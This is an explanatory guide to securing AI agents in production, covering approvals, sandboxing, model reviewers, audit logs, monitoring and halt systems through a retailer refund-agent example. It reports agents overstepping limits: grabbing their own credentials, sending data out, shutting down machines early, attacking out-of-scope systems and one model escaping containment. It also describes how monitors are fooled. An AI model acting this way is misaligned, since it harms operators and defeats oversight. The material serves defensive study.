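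OpenAI advises showing approvers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A support worker learns almost nothing from the prompt "Allow payment service?" For a €140 refund, the screen should show the amount, the card, the delivery record, any earlier refunds, the photo and the rule that held the request. It should separate database records from the customer's message and the agent's summary, because an attacker may have influenced both the message and the summary. The approval should apply only to that exact call and expire if unused.

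People may also be better at judging a plan than a series of small steps. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they probably reject some plans over quality rather than safety. Approving a plan does little good if the agent can depart from it, so this approach works best with a system like CaMeL, whose interpreter runs only the approved program.

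### Replacing approvals with a restricted environment

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what they and their colleagues learned from a year of running it. They argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system, "one click at a time". They would rather put controls where the agent can't change them and let it work freely inside. Four incidents led them to this view, none involving an attacker:

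| What the agent did | Boundary that failed | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained and stored its own GitHub credentials | The agent could read the harness's files | The agent's code runs in a separate small virtual machine, and a proxy adds credentials outside it |
| Sent a test image to a public text-recognition service | The network allowed the connection | The network blocks outgoing connections by default |
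| Copied a customer's credential into its findings and memory | Nothing removed secrets from tool results | An internal pilot filters tool results before the model sees them |
| Shut down a virtual machine after three of five safety checks | The approval policy didn't cover that route | Every change in production needs approval |

The first two changes replace approvals. The agent can install packages and run programs inside its virtual machine without asking, because a mistake there has little effect outside. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

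The shutdown is different because the agent had legitimate access to a production system and used it at the wrong time. Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, holds every change for approval and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that will assess each change by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can go ahead. Microsoft describes this guard as the least settled part of the design. For this incident, the gateway could simply refuse any shutdown until it had received all five results.

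Microsoft also recently closed two gaps in its controls. The agent could reach a blocked action by another route, and an MCP server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it. The case for restricting the environment is therefore strong for work that can stay inside it, but Microsoft still relies on people for changes to live systems.

### Models that review other models

In the Codex snapshot, 720 actions required access beyond the sandbox. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. OpenAI says this feature, called auto-review, changes the reviewer without granting new permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should refuse, including sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and causing irreversible damage.

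A reviewing model can be manipulated too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain an attack. A quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check examines only the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

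| Test | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 83% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| OpenAI, invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |
| OpenAI, invented prompt injections, three main types | 99.3% |
| OpenAI, the same with deletion and data tampering added | 90.2% |

The companies used different tests, so the table can't show whose reviewer is better. The 52 real cases are the most informative, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

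OpenAI has also tested its production safeguards, which weren't in use during the Hugging Face incident, on behaviour from that incident. In preliminary experiments, it found that the production version of Codex's harness and instructions could reduce models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions used for research. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the counts behind them.

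Even so, OpenAI says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons. Testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check actions.

For the retailer, having a model review the coding agent's commands is probably better than asking programmers to approve hundreds of them, as long as the agent stays in its virtual machine and a person reviews the finished change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

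A reviewer for the refund agent could look for things the six rules can't detect, such as the same complaint arriving from ten accounts. The reviewer should be able to hold a refund that the rules allow, but not release one that they hold or refuse. If an attacker fools the reviewer, the six rules still apply. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would hold about one legitimate refund every two days.

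## Recording inputs, outputs and actions

A reviewing model can spot the same complaint from ten accounts only if the system has kept all ten. The retailer needs the same records when a customer disputes a refund or when a rule turns out to be wrong. Programmers already keep application logs to find bugs, but these often contain little more than times and error messages. A company keeps an audit log so that it can later check who did what, when, under whose authority and with what result.

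### The questions and the fields

Three weeks after Maria's refund, somebody in the finance department asks why the retailer paid her €35. The log should contain enough to answer five questions:

- Who started the work, and what authority did the agent have?
- Which copy of the agent did it, using which model and instructions?
- What had the model read when it asked for the refund?
- What exactly did it ask for, and who or what allowed it?
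- What changed as a result?

The minimum list of fields in OpenAI's guide covers most of this. It makes sense to add the versions of the model and its standing instructions (the prompt), because the same message can lead to a different request after either changes.

| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Initiating person | Whose request the agent was handling |
| Agent instance | Which running copy acted |
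| Task | The purpose and limits of the work |
| Model and prompt version | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Input references | Which texts the model had read |
| Tool call | The exact action and its arguments |
| Policy decision | Which rules applied and what they returned |
| Approval | Who agreed, if anyone had to |
| Result | What the tool returned |
| Effect | What changed outside the agent |

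This is the record for Maria's refund, with the long identifiers shortened:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-10T14:06:12+01:00",
  "trace_id": "7c1e...", "span_id": "a04b...",
  "initiator": {"customer": "c-20417", "signed_in_with": "passkey"},
  "agent": {"name": "support/refund-agent", "version": "3.2", "copy": 7},
  "task": {"id": "t-5531", "purpose": "complaint about order 8812",
           "token_id": "91d2..."},
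  "model": {"requested": "support-model",
            "used": "support-model-2026-10-18"},
  "prompt_version": "refund-instructions-41",
  "inputs": [
    {"source": "customer message", "ref": "m-88213", "hash": "9f2c..."},
    {"source": "order database", "ref": "copy-30977", "hash": "51ab..."},
    {"source": "photo agent", "value": "damaged"}
  ],
  "tool_call": {"id": "call-3", "tool": "create_refund",
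                "order": 8812, "amount_eur": 35.00},
  "policy": {
    "version": "refund-rules-12", "decision": "allow",
    "rules": [2, 3, 4, 5],
    "facts": {"delivered": "2026-11-03", "earlier_refunds": 0,
              "order_price_eur": 35.00, "total_before_eur": 4940.00}
  },
  "approval": "not required",
  "result": {"status": "accepted", "payment_id": "p-60718"},
  "effect": {"refunded_eur": 35.00, "to": "card used for purchase",
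             "source": "payment provider's statement, 2026-11-11"}
}
```

The harness, the gateway and the payment service each write part of this record, and a log server joins the parts. The harness should log the request before sending it and add the result afterwards. If its machine crashes in between, the log will contain a request with no result, so staff will know to check with the payment service. A harness that logged only completed actions would leave no entry for a refund that was sent just before a crash.

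The log records a tool's result and its actual effect in separate fields because they can differ. A bank can reject a refund that the payment service accepted, and a tampered tool can return a false confirmation, as in the shopping example from Siu and colleagues. The record of the effect should therefore come from a source other than the tool, such as the payment provider's daily statement.

The approval field reads "not required" because an empty field could also mean that the approval was lost. The policy field includes the facts the gateway used, so anyone with the same version of the rules can recheck the decision. Refused requests also need records. OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that occurred.

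### Traces and shared identifiers

Engineers follow a request through several programs by means of traces. A span is the record of one operation, with its start and end times, and a trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. Each span includes the identifier of the trace and of the span that caused it, so software can arrange them as a tree:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├─ chat support-model              requests order 8812
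├─ execute_tool get_order
├─ chat support-model              requests a €35 refund
├─ execute_tool create_refund
│  ├─ gateway: check rules         allow
│  └─ payment service: refund      accepted
├─ chat support-model              chooses an email template
└─ execute_tool send_template
```

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for such records so that software from different companies can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate kinds of span for model calls and tool calls. A model span can include the model the program requested, the model that answered, the settings and the number of tokens. A tool span can include the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

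By default, these spans omit the model's instructions, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls, which may be large or sensitive. The default trace for Maria's refund would show that the agent called `create_refund` without an error, but not how much it refunded or for which order. The retailer should record the arguments for this tool, since an amount and an order number reveal little about Maria. It can leave out the arguments for tools that handle free text.

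A bigger gap is that OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no fields for the person who authorised the task, a policy engine's decision or an approval, though it does include the agent's identifier and version. The retailer can add its own fields for these. The standard field names may also change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Each log entry should therefore state which version of the names it follows.

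Many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is enough for measuring speed. But if a retailer kept a random 10% of its traces, it would on average have records of only 5 out of 50 fraudulent refunds. Companies therefore have to keep every record of refunds, emails and other consequential actions.

No single log covers a whole task. OpenAI describes what the harness, the gateway and the endpoint (the machine the agent runs on) each record. The retailer also has the payment service's log.

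| Log | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the model calls and the credentials used | Whatever a program on the same machine does outside the harness |
| Gateway | Each attempted call, the authority behind it and the decision | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| Endpoint | Programs, files and network connections | Which customer a program was working for |
| Payment service | Refunds issued | What led the agent to request them |

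Matching log entries by time doesn't work well. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent starts about seven a minute, so if each lasts two minutes, about 14 are running at once. Two customers may receive €35 refunds within the same second, and the clocks on two machines may differ by more than a second. All the logs therefore need to contain the same trace and task identifiers.

The harness can send these identifiers with every call, but a compromised harness could attach the wrong ones, so the gateway should take the task identifier from the signed task token. The photo agent's actions are easier to log by task because it gets a new virtual machine for each photo. The system that starts the machine can label it with the task, and everything in that machine's endpoint log then belongs to that task. The courier won't use the retailer's identifiers, so the harness should save the reference number that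 the courier returns.

When a provider runs the agent on its own platform, the company using the agent may not be able to get some of these logs. OpenAI advises such companies to understand what evidence the provider can supply, which is best done before signing the contract.

### What agent software records today

Many harnesses would give the retailer little to start from. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026), a survey published in April, examined 70 publicly available agent projects. Wei found them by searching code repositories, reading related papers and following references, and fixed the list on 23 March. Most projects had to have at least about 500 lines of code and do more than send one prompt to a model. The source code was open for 67 of the projects. For the other three, Wei relied on public material, including leaked source code in one case.

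AI agents helped to search the code, and people made the final judgements. People also checked 15 of the projects again, and the two rounds agreed on 94% of the fields before any discussion. The projects kept these records of security events:

| Audit records | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Basic text logs | 35% |
| Structured records of actions, actors and times | 20% |
| Tamper-evident records | 5% |

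These shares are approximate, since Wei gives no counts and no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 35% or 5%. They also describe software, not the companies that use it. A small teaching project counts as much as a widely used product, and a company whose harness keeps no structured records can add them at its gateway. Still, 83% of the projects isolated the agent's code at least a little, while only 60% kept any log of security events, so developers seem to have paid more attention to restricting agents than to recording them.

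Wei also reports that strong isolation tends to come with structured safety controls, including audit records. In the survey, 89% of projects are said to combine container isolation with such controls, but only 31% are said to use containers, so the two figures can't both be right. The retailer shouldn't assume that a harness with a good sandbox also keeps good records.

### What the model's stated reasoning adds

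Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The harness can store this reasoning if the provider returns it, but some providers return only a summary. OpenTelemetry's list has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which measures only the length of the reasoning.

OpenAI suggests that harness logs can often help to explain why an agent acted. Records of the task and the policy decision do this, but the model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. Suppose the stored reasoning for a doubtful refund includes "the customer says a manager has already approved this". An investigator can use it to find the relevant sentence in the customer's message, but not to establish that the sentence caused the refund. The reasoning is more text that the model generated from the same inputs. It can leave out something that influenced the refund or include something that made no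 difference, and an attacker's message can shape it.

Rerunning the request gives better evidence. Suppose an investigator sends the stored input to the same model 20 times, with imitation tools that can't move money, and the model requests the refund 18 times. With the sentence about the manager removed, it requests the refund only 2 of 20 times. The sentence clearly affected the model's decision, whatever the reasoning contained.

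This test requires the exact input, the model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. OpenTelemetry has fields for the temperature and for the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely to return the same answer. The seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, so the investigator needs many runs. If the provider has retired the model by then, the stored reasoning may be the only clue left. The log should label that reasoning as model output and keep it out of the policy and approval fields.

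### Full content, redacted content or references

A record like Maria's takes up less than 5 KB. If each task produces 20 events of 5 KB, the daily total is

10,000 × 20 × 5 KB = 1,000,000 KB = 1 GB

An event that includes everything the model read might take up 200 KB, which makes

10,000 × 20 × 200 KB = 40,000,000 KB = 40 GB

Over 183 days (about six months), the small events add up to 183 GB and the large ones to 7,320 GB.

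At an assumed price of €0.02 per GB per month, simple storage for 7.3 TB costs about €146 a month. Services that make logs searchable tend to charge more. If one charges €0.50 for each GB it receives, 40 GB a day costs about €600 a month, compared with €15 for 1 GB a day. A retailer of this size can afford either, so the choice should depend mainly on who might read the content and what an investigator will need.

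| What the log contains | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full content | An investigator can reconstruct and rerun any request | Anyone who can read the log can read every customer's messages |
| Redacted content | Staff can search it for routine problems with less risk | Redaction can miss personal details or remove part of an attack |
| References to content stored elsewhere | The content can have its own access rules and deletion date | A reference is useless if the content has gone |

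OpenTelemetry offers three options: leaving content out, recording it in the spans, or storing it elsewhere and recording references to it. It recommends references for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, but has not yet documented a common way to write them. A location and a hash would be enough for the retailer. The hash lets an investigator check that the stored text is the text the model received.

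The reference has to point to a saved copy. If it pointed to the live record of order 8812, an investigator would find the order with the refund already on it, instead of the version the model received.

Separate storage also saves space. The harness sends the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every model call, so a full log contains the same text many times. If the retailer has already stored 150 KB of each 200 KB event, it can refer to the existing copy and store only the remaining 50 KB, which comes to 10 GB a day.

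The retailer could then keep event records for 183 days and content for 90 days, which takes

183 × 1 GB + 90 × 10 GB = 1,083 GB

or about 1.1 TB. Keeping content for only 30 days would save 600 GB but could lose the start of a slow incident, such as the 54-day one at OpenAI. Notes in the agent's memory need an exception. A false note can cause harm months after the agent saved it, so the retailer should keep the text behind a note for as long as the note exists.

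### Hash chains, Merkle trees and outside anchors

An agent with permission to delete files can delete logs, as the update agent did in the example from the Five Eyes agencies. The agent shouldn't have access to the log, and the programs that write to it should be able to add entries but not change or remove them. The log server's administrator, or an attacker with the same access, could still change or remove entries. In a tamper-evident log, other people can detect such changes.

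The simplest design is a hash chain. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a value of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. For each event e_i, the log server calculates

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

where || means joining the two pieces of data and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose Maria's refund is event 500 and somebody changes €35 to €350. That changes h_500, which is part of the input to h_501, and so on to the end of the chain. Anyone who has kept a later hash can recalculate the chain and find that it no longer matches.

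An attacker who controls the log server can recalculate the chain too. Doing so for a day's 200,000 events would take an ordinary computer a few seconds. The attacker could also delete the latest entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

Anchoring prevents both by storing a copy of the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it. An auditor, a timestamping service or an account controlled by another department could hold the copies. If the retailer anchors the log every hour, it sends only 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes a day, and an attacker can rewrite at most about 8,300 events (an average hour's worth) without causing a mismatch. Anchoring every minute reduces this to about 140. Airlock's outside ledger serves the same purpose for web connections.

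A hash chain makes it awkward to prove a single entry to an outsider. If Maria's bank asks for proof that event 500 is genuine, the retailer has to hand over every later event up to the next anchor, including other customers' records, so that the bank can recalculate the chain.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The log server hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four events, then

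root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

To prove the third event, the retailer supplies the event itself, d, and H(a || b). The bank calculates c from the event, combines it with the other two values and compares the outcome with the anchored root. Four events need two hashes, and each doubling of the number of events adds one more. Since

2¹⁷ = 131,072 < 200,000 ≤ 262,144 = 2¹⁸

a proof for one of the day's 200,000 events needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The bank sees Maria's event and no other customer's.

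Hashes and anchors reveal only changes made to an entry after it has entered the log. If an attacker takes over the gateway and makes it record "allow" for a refund that the rules forbid, the false entry still gets a valid hash. If a program issues refunds without going through the gateway, the log may have no entry for them. Numbering the entries from each source helps to detect entries lost on the way to the log server, but an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the numbering.

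The retailer has to compare the log with independent records to find false and missing entries. If the payment provider's statement lists 141 refunds and the log lists 140, somebody needs to look for the extra one. Comparing the amounts would also reveal a €350 refund that the log records as €35.

### Private data in stored prompts

The order database returns only one customer's records at a time. A log of full content undoes that protection by collecting everyone's messages in one place. At 10,000 messages a day, it would hold 900,000 after 90 days. Customers also write more than the retailer needs to know. Someone reporting a cracked kettle may describe a burn and its medical treatment.

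Investigators, however, may need the exact text, because an attack can depend on one hidden line or unusual character that redaction software may remove along with the personal details. OpenAI compromises by preserving the references and decision records that a review needs, while minimising and protecting the content.

The log should never contain working passwords, access tokens or full card numbers, because no investigator needs them. They usually have a recognisable format, so software can remove most of them before the harness stores anything. Names, addresses and medical details are harder to recognise. If each of the day's 10,000 messages contains three such details and the software finds 99% of them, it still misses 300 a day. The retailer therefore has to protect even the redacted log as personal data.

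Encryption protects the content if someone copies the storage. The retailer can encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and keep the keys in another service, so a thief would need to break into both. Separate keys also help with deletion. Once the retailer destroys every copy of Maria's key, nobody can read her messages, even in old backups.

Access to logs should depend on what each person does. Someone handling a refund may need its event record, but rarely the full text the model read. An investigator could be required to enter a case number and get a colleague's approval before opening that text, and the system should log each access. OpenAI warns that using agents to evaluate evidence can leak private data. Stored messages may still contain working prompt injections, so an AI agent that reads them needs the same limits as the agent that received them.

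Deletion conflicts with tamper evidence if the hash chain covers the full content, because no one can recalculate the chain after a message is deleted. The chain should cover only the event records, each of which contains a hash of the content. The retailer can then delete the content after 90 days and still verify the chain.

A plain hash isn't always safe to keep. If the content was a phone number, somebody could hash every possible number until one matched. The log server should add a random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the content and delete the two together.

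Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. The retailer should therefore write down why it chose 90 days, and keep content for longer only in particular cases, such as a disputed refund or an open investigation. The event records are personal data too, because the customer number links them to Maria.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

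The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that assessed customers' credit to decide who may pay the retailer in instalments probably would be.

Three articles of the Act deal with logs:

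- Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and the logs under their control, along with deployers' other duties.

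Six months can be as long as 184 days, so a system that deletes logs after 183 days could delete them one day too early. A company that builds a credit agent and puts it into service under its own name counts as both a provider and a deployer, so all three articles apply to it.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German technology association, lists the purposes of logging under Article 12. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires the logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

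An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| System | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products that EU product law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

A stand-alone system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a modification. A company that relies on the exception for older systems will therefore need to show what it has changed since December 2027, and a log of model and prompt versions is the obvious evidence.

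Article 12 sets no format and doesn't require tamper evidence. Two standards are meant to supply more detail, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates its requirements to the Act. If the EU formally adopts the European standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching parts of the Act.

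Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it describes common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. The draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on privacy, storage and retention, and how to choose which events to log. The contents list in the German standards body's edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also includes a table of traceability levels.

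Public consultation on that draft ran until 20 August, according to Danish Standards. A related standard on quality management is further ahead. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the EU published the standard's reference in the Official Journal in October.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, as summarized by VDE, would have AI systems log their routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, and it would require long-term storage only where regulation or law does. It also provides for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Anyone outside the company who receives logs would have to be able to store them securely and delete them when they are no longer needed.

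Most of the information the draft lists concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. This would suit a credit system that crashes or returns an invalid score. But if a malicious instruction in an uploaded bank statement causes the agent to approve a loan, every operation succeeds and there may be no error to log. A company would still need to record which documents the model read and which rules allowed the approval.

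## Detecting harmful actions, stopping them and investigating

A refund that an attacker persuaded the agent to issue looks much like a legitimate one in the log, so alerts triggered only by error messages will not detect it. The retailer has to decide which other events should alert a person and what that person should do next.

### What should trigger an alert

Refused calls are a good place to start looking for harmful actions. The gateway lets the agent look up only the signed-in customer's orders, so a chat with an honest customer should produce almost no refusals. Five in one chat suggest that somebody is testing what the gateway will block, or that the latest prompt version is causing the agent to make the wrong calls. The gateway has prevented harm so far, but an attacker may next try a route it doesn't cover.

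| Signal | Alert for the refund agent | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused calls | Five refusals in one chat | A prompt update makes the agent request the wrong orders |
| New destination | Any attempt to reach an unlisted address | A supplier has moved its service |
| Credential use | A token arrives from a machine that isn't running the agent | A restart has moved a copy to another machine |
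| Spending | Half the day's refund allowance has gone by 10:00 | A batch of kettles was faulty |
| Volume | One chat leads to 30 tool calls | The complaint covers several orders |

Some of these counts should also run across chats, because an attacker with ten accounts can stay below every limit that applies to a single account. Missing log entries should also trigger an alert. If a copy of the agent keeps issuing refunds but its harness stops sending log entries, somebody may have switched off the logging.

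### Rules, baselines and monitoring models

A fixed rule compares an event with a limit chosen in advance. The rule about unlisted addresses takes few resources to run, is easy to test and works on the first attempt, but fixed rules catch only what their writers thought of.

A statistical baseline compares activity with its usual level. Suppose the gateway refuses 20 calls on an average day. If refusals occur independently, their standard deviation is about √20 ≈ 4.5, and a threshold three standard deviations above the average is

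20 + 3 × 4.5 = 33.5

Chance alone would produce a day with 34 or more refusals about once a year. Real refusals come in clusters, since one confused chat can cause several, so the retailer should check the threshold against its own past counts. An attacker who causes five extra refusals a day would set off this alert only about one day in twenty, although the fixed rule would catch all five if they came in one chat. An attacker can also raise the count slowly until the software treats the higher level as normal.

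A monitoring model can read the conversations themselves and detect that ten accounts are telling the same story in different words. It costs more to run than a rule, and the text it reads can mislead it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system for research models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

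The retailer can't copy the detectors if its provider returns only text, but it can still monitor in layers. Rules and baselines can check all 10,000 daily tasks, and a monitoring model can read the tasks they flag, every unusually large refund, and a random sample of the rest.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 tasks are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

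real alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About one alarm in 12 is real. Staff spend about nine hours a day on the 109 alarms, at five minutes each. If only one task a day is harmful, about one alarm in 112 is real, even though the monitor's accuracy is unchanged.

The meaning of "1%" matters as well. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and each task has 20 actions, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

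1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

or about 1,800 tasks a day.

Staff who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened with automated flags on the company's model training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check some of them.

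A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms staff have to review. If it passes on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff see about 8 real alarms and 5 false ones a day, but miss roughly one more harmful task. This calculation assumes that the monitors make different mistakes, but a persuasive lie in a customer's message could lead both to the same error.

The false-alarm rate should also determine how the system responds to an alarm. Attempts to reach an unlisted address are rare enough that the system can stop the run automatically. When a monitoring model flags a refund, the system should only hold the payment, since ending the chat would cut off many honest customers. Anthropic chose the stricter response for its test environments, where ending a harmless run does little harm. When a new classifier detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks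 the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### From the alert to normal service

Suppose the retailer has not yet narrowed its refund tokens to single orders, so one token covers any refund for 15 minutes. At 14:06, an alert reports that a token belonging to copy 7 of the agent has arrived from an unfamiliar machine. The staff on duty should then work in this order:

1. Stop the run by freezing copy 7's machine from outside.
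2. Revoke the run's authority, including its tokens, the certificate it uses to get new ones and anything it delegated to other agents.
3. Contain the affected tool or destination, in this case by switching off agent refunds at the payment service.
4. Check downstream effects, such as payments, emails and saved notes.
5. Repair the boundary that failed and reverse what can be reversed.
6. Resume, starting with limited work.

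Two people can do the first two steps at the same time. Freezing the machine is better than deleting it because its memory and files may show how the attacker got in.

Sending an agent a message is a poor way to stop it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of tests in which its models had attacked real systems. Its researchers replayed parts of one run by Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The harness or the machine's manager should therefore end the run, regardless of how the model responds to the message.

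Here is what each step achieves in the case of copy 7:

| Time | What happens | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Copy 7 receives a token valid until 14:15 | Any refund within the limits |
| 14:05 | An attacker uses a stolen copy of the token, and the payment service queues a €100 refund for 14:30 | More refunds from either machine |
| 14:06 | The alert goes off and staff freeze copy 7 | The attacker can keep using the token, and the queued refund will go out |
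| 14:08 | Staff revoke the token and certificate | The queued refund will go out, and a payment service that checks only signatures will accept the token until 14:15 |
| 14:10 | Staff switch off agent refunds and cancel the queued one | The token can't produce any more refunds |

If staff had revoked the token but left copy 7 running, the copy would still have had its customers' messages in memory. The email service would still have sent any emails the copy had already passed to it. Stopping the program, revoking its authority and cancelling its queued work are separate jobs, often done in three different systems.

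How much to switch off depends on the cause. If only copy 7's machine is affected, the other nine copies can keep running. If the fault is in a shared tool or prompt, all ten need to stop, and a two-hour stop would delay about 830 customers. Until staff know the cause, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent answer questions about orders but have it pass all refund requests to staff.

For the downstream check, staff can search the logs for the token, copy 7 and the unfamiliar machine, then compare the results with the payment provider's statement. They also need to find any notes copy 7 saved, because a false note could cause the problem again after the repair.

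The repair has to cover other routes through the same boundary, but OpenAI's repair of its package server in early July 2026 did not. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. The retailer could restart with one copy and have staff approve its refunds for a day.

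### What a 35-second stop leaves out

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks jobs across OpenAI's research computers, including training, tests and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the system stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. Caching these permissions causes the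 delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to reduce towards zero.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no model output until it is working again. The retailer could do the same for refunds. During an outage, customers would then go to staff, which is better than leaving the agent running with no way to stop it.

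The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to intervene. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. A response that meets both targets could therefore still take an hour to reach the halt order. A program copying ten customer records a second would copy 36,000 in that hour and 350 more in the 35 seconds.

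The order also has to work. On 20 September a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In minutes, that is up to

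15 + 3 + 150 = 168

If a 35-second halt had worked as soon as the person acknowledged the alert, the total would have been under 19 minutes, most of it spent on detection. So Control Room is a large improvement on what happened in September, if it works in a real emergency.

Stopping a model's output may not stop everything the model has started. A script can keep running, a copied token can remain valid and a queued payment can go out. The figure also applies to OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI says that its public services have separate means of taking a model offline, but a retailer using one of those services still needs its own switch for its agent.

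### Searching old records: Anthropic's evaluation incidents

A halt system can't stop an action that nobody has noticed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models reached the systems of three real organisations during tests built by a partner company, Irregular. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

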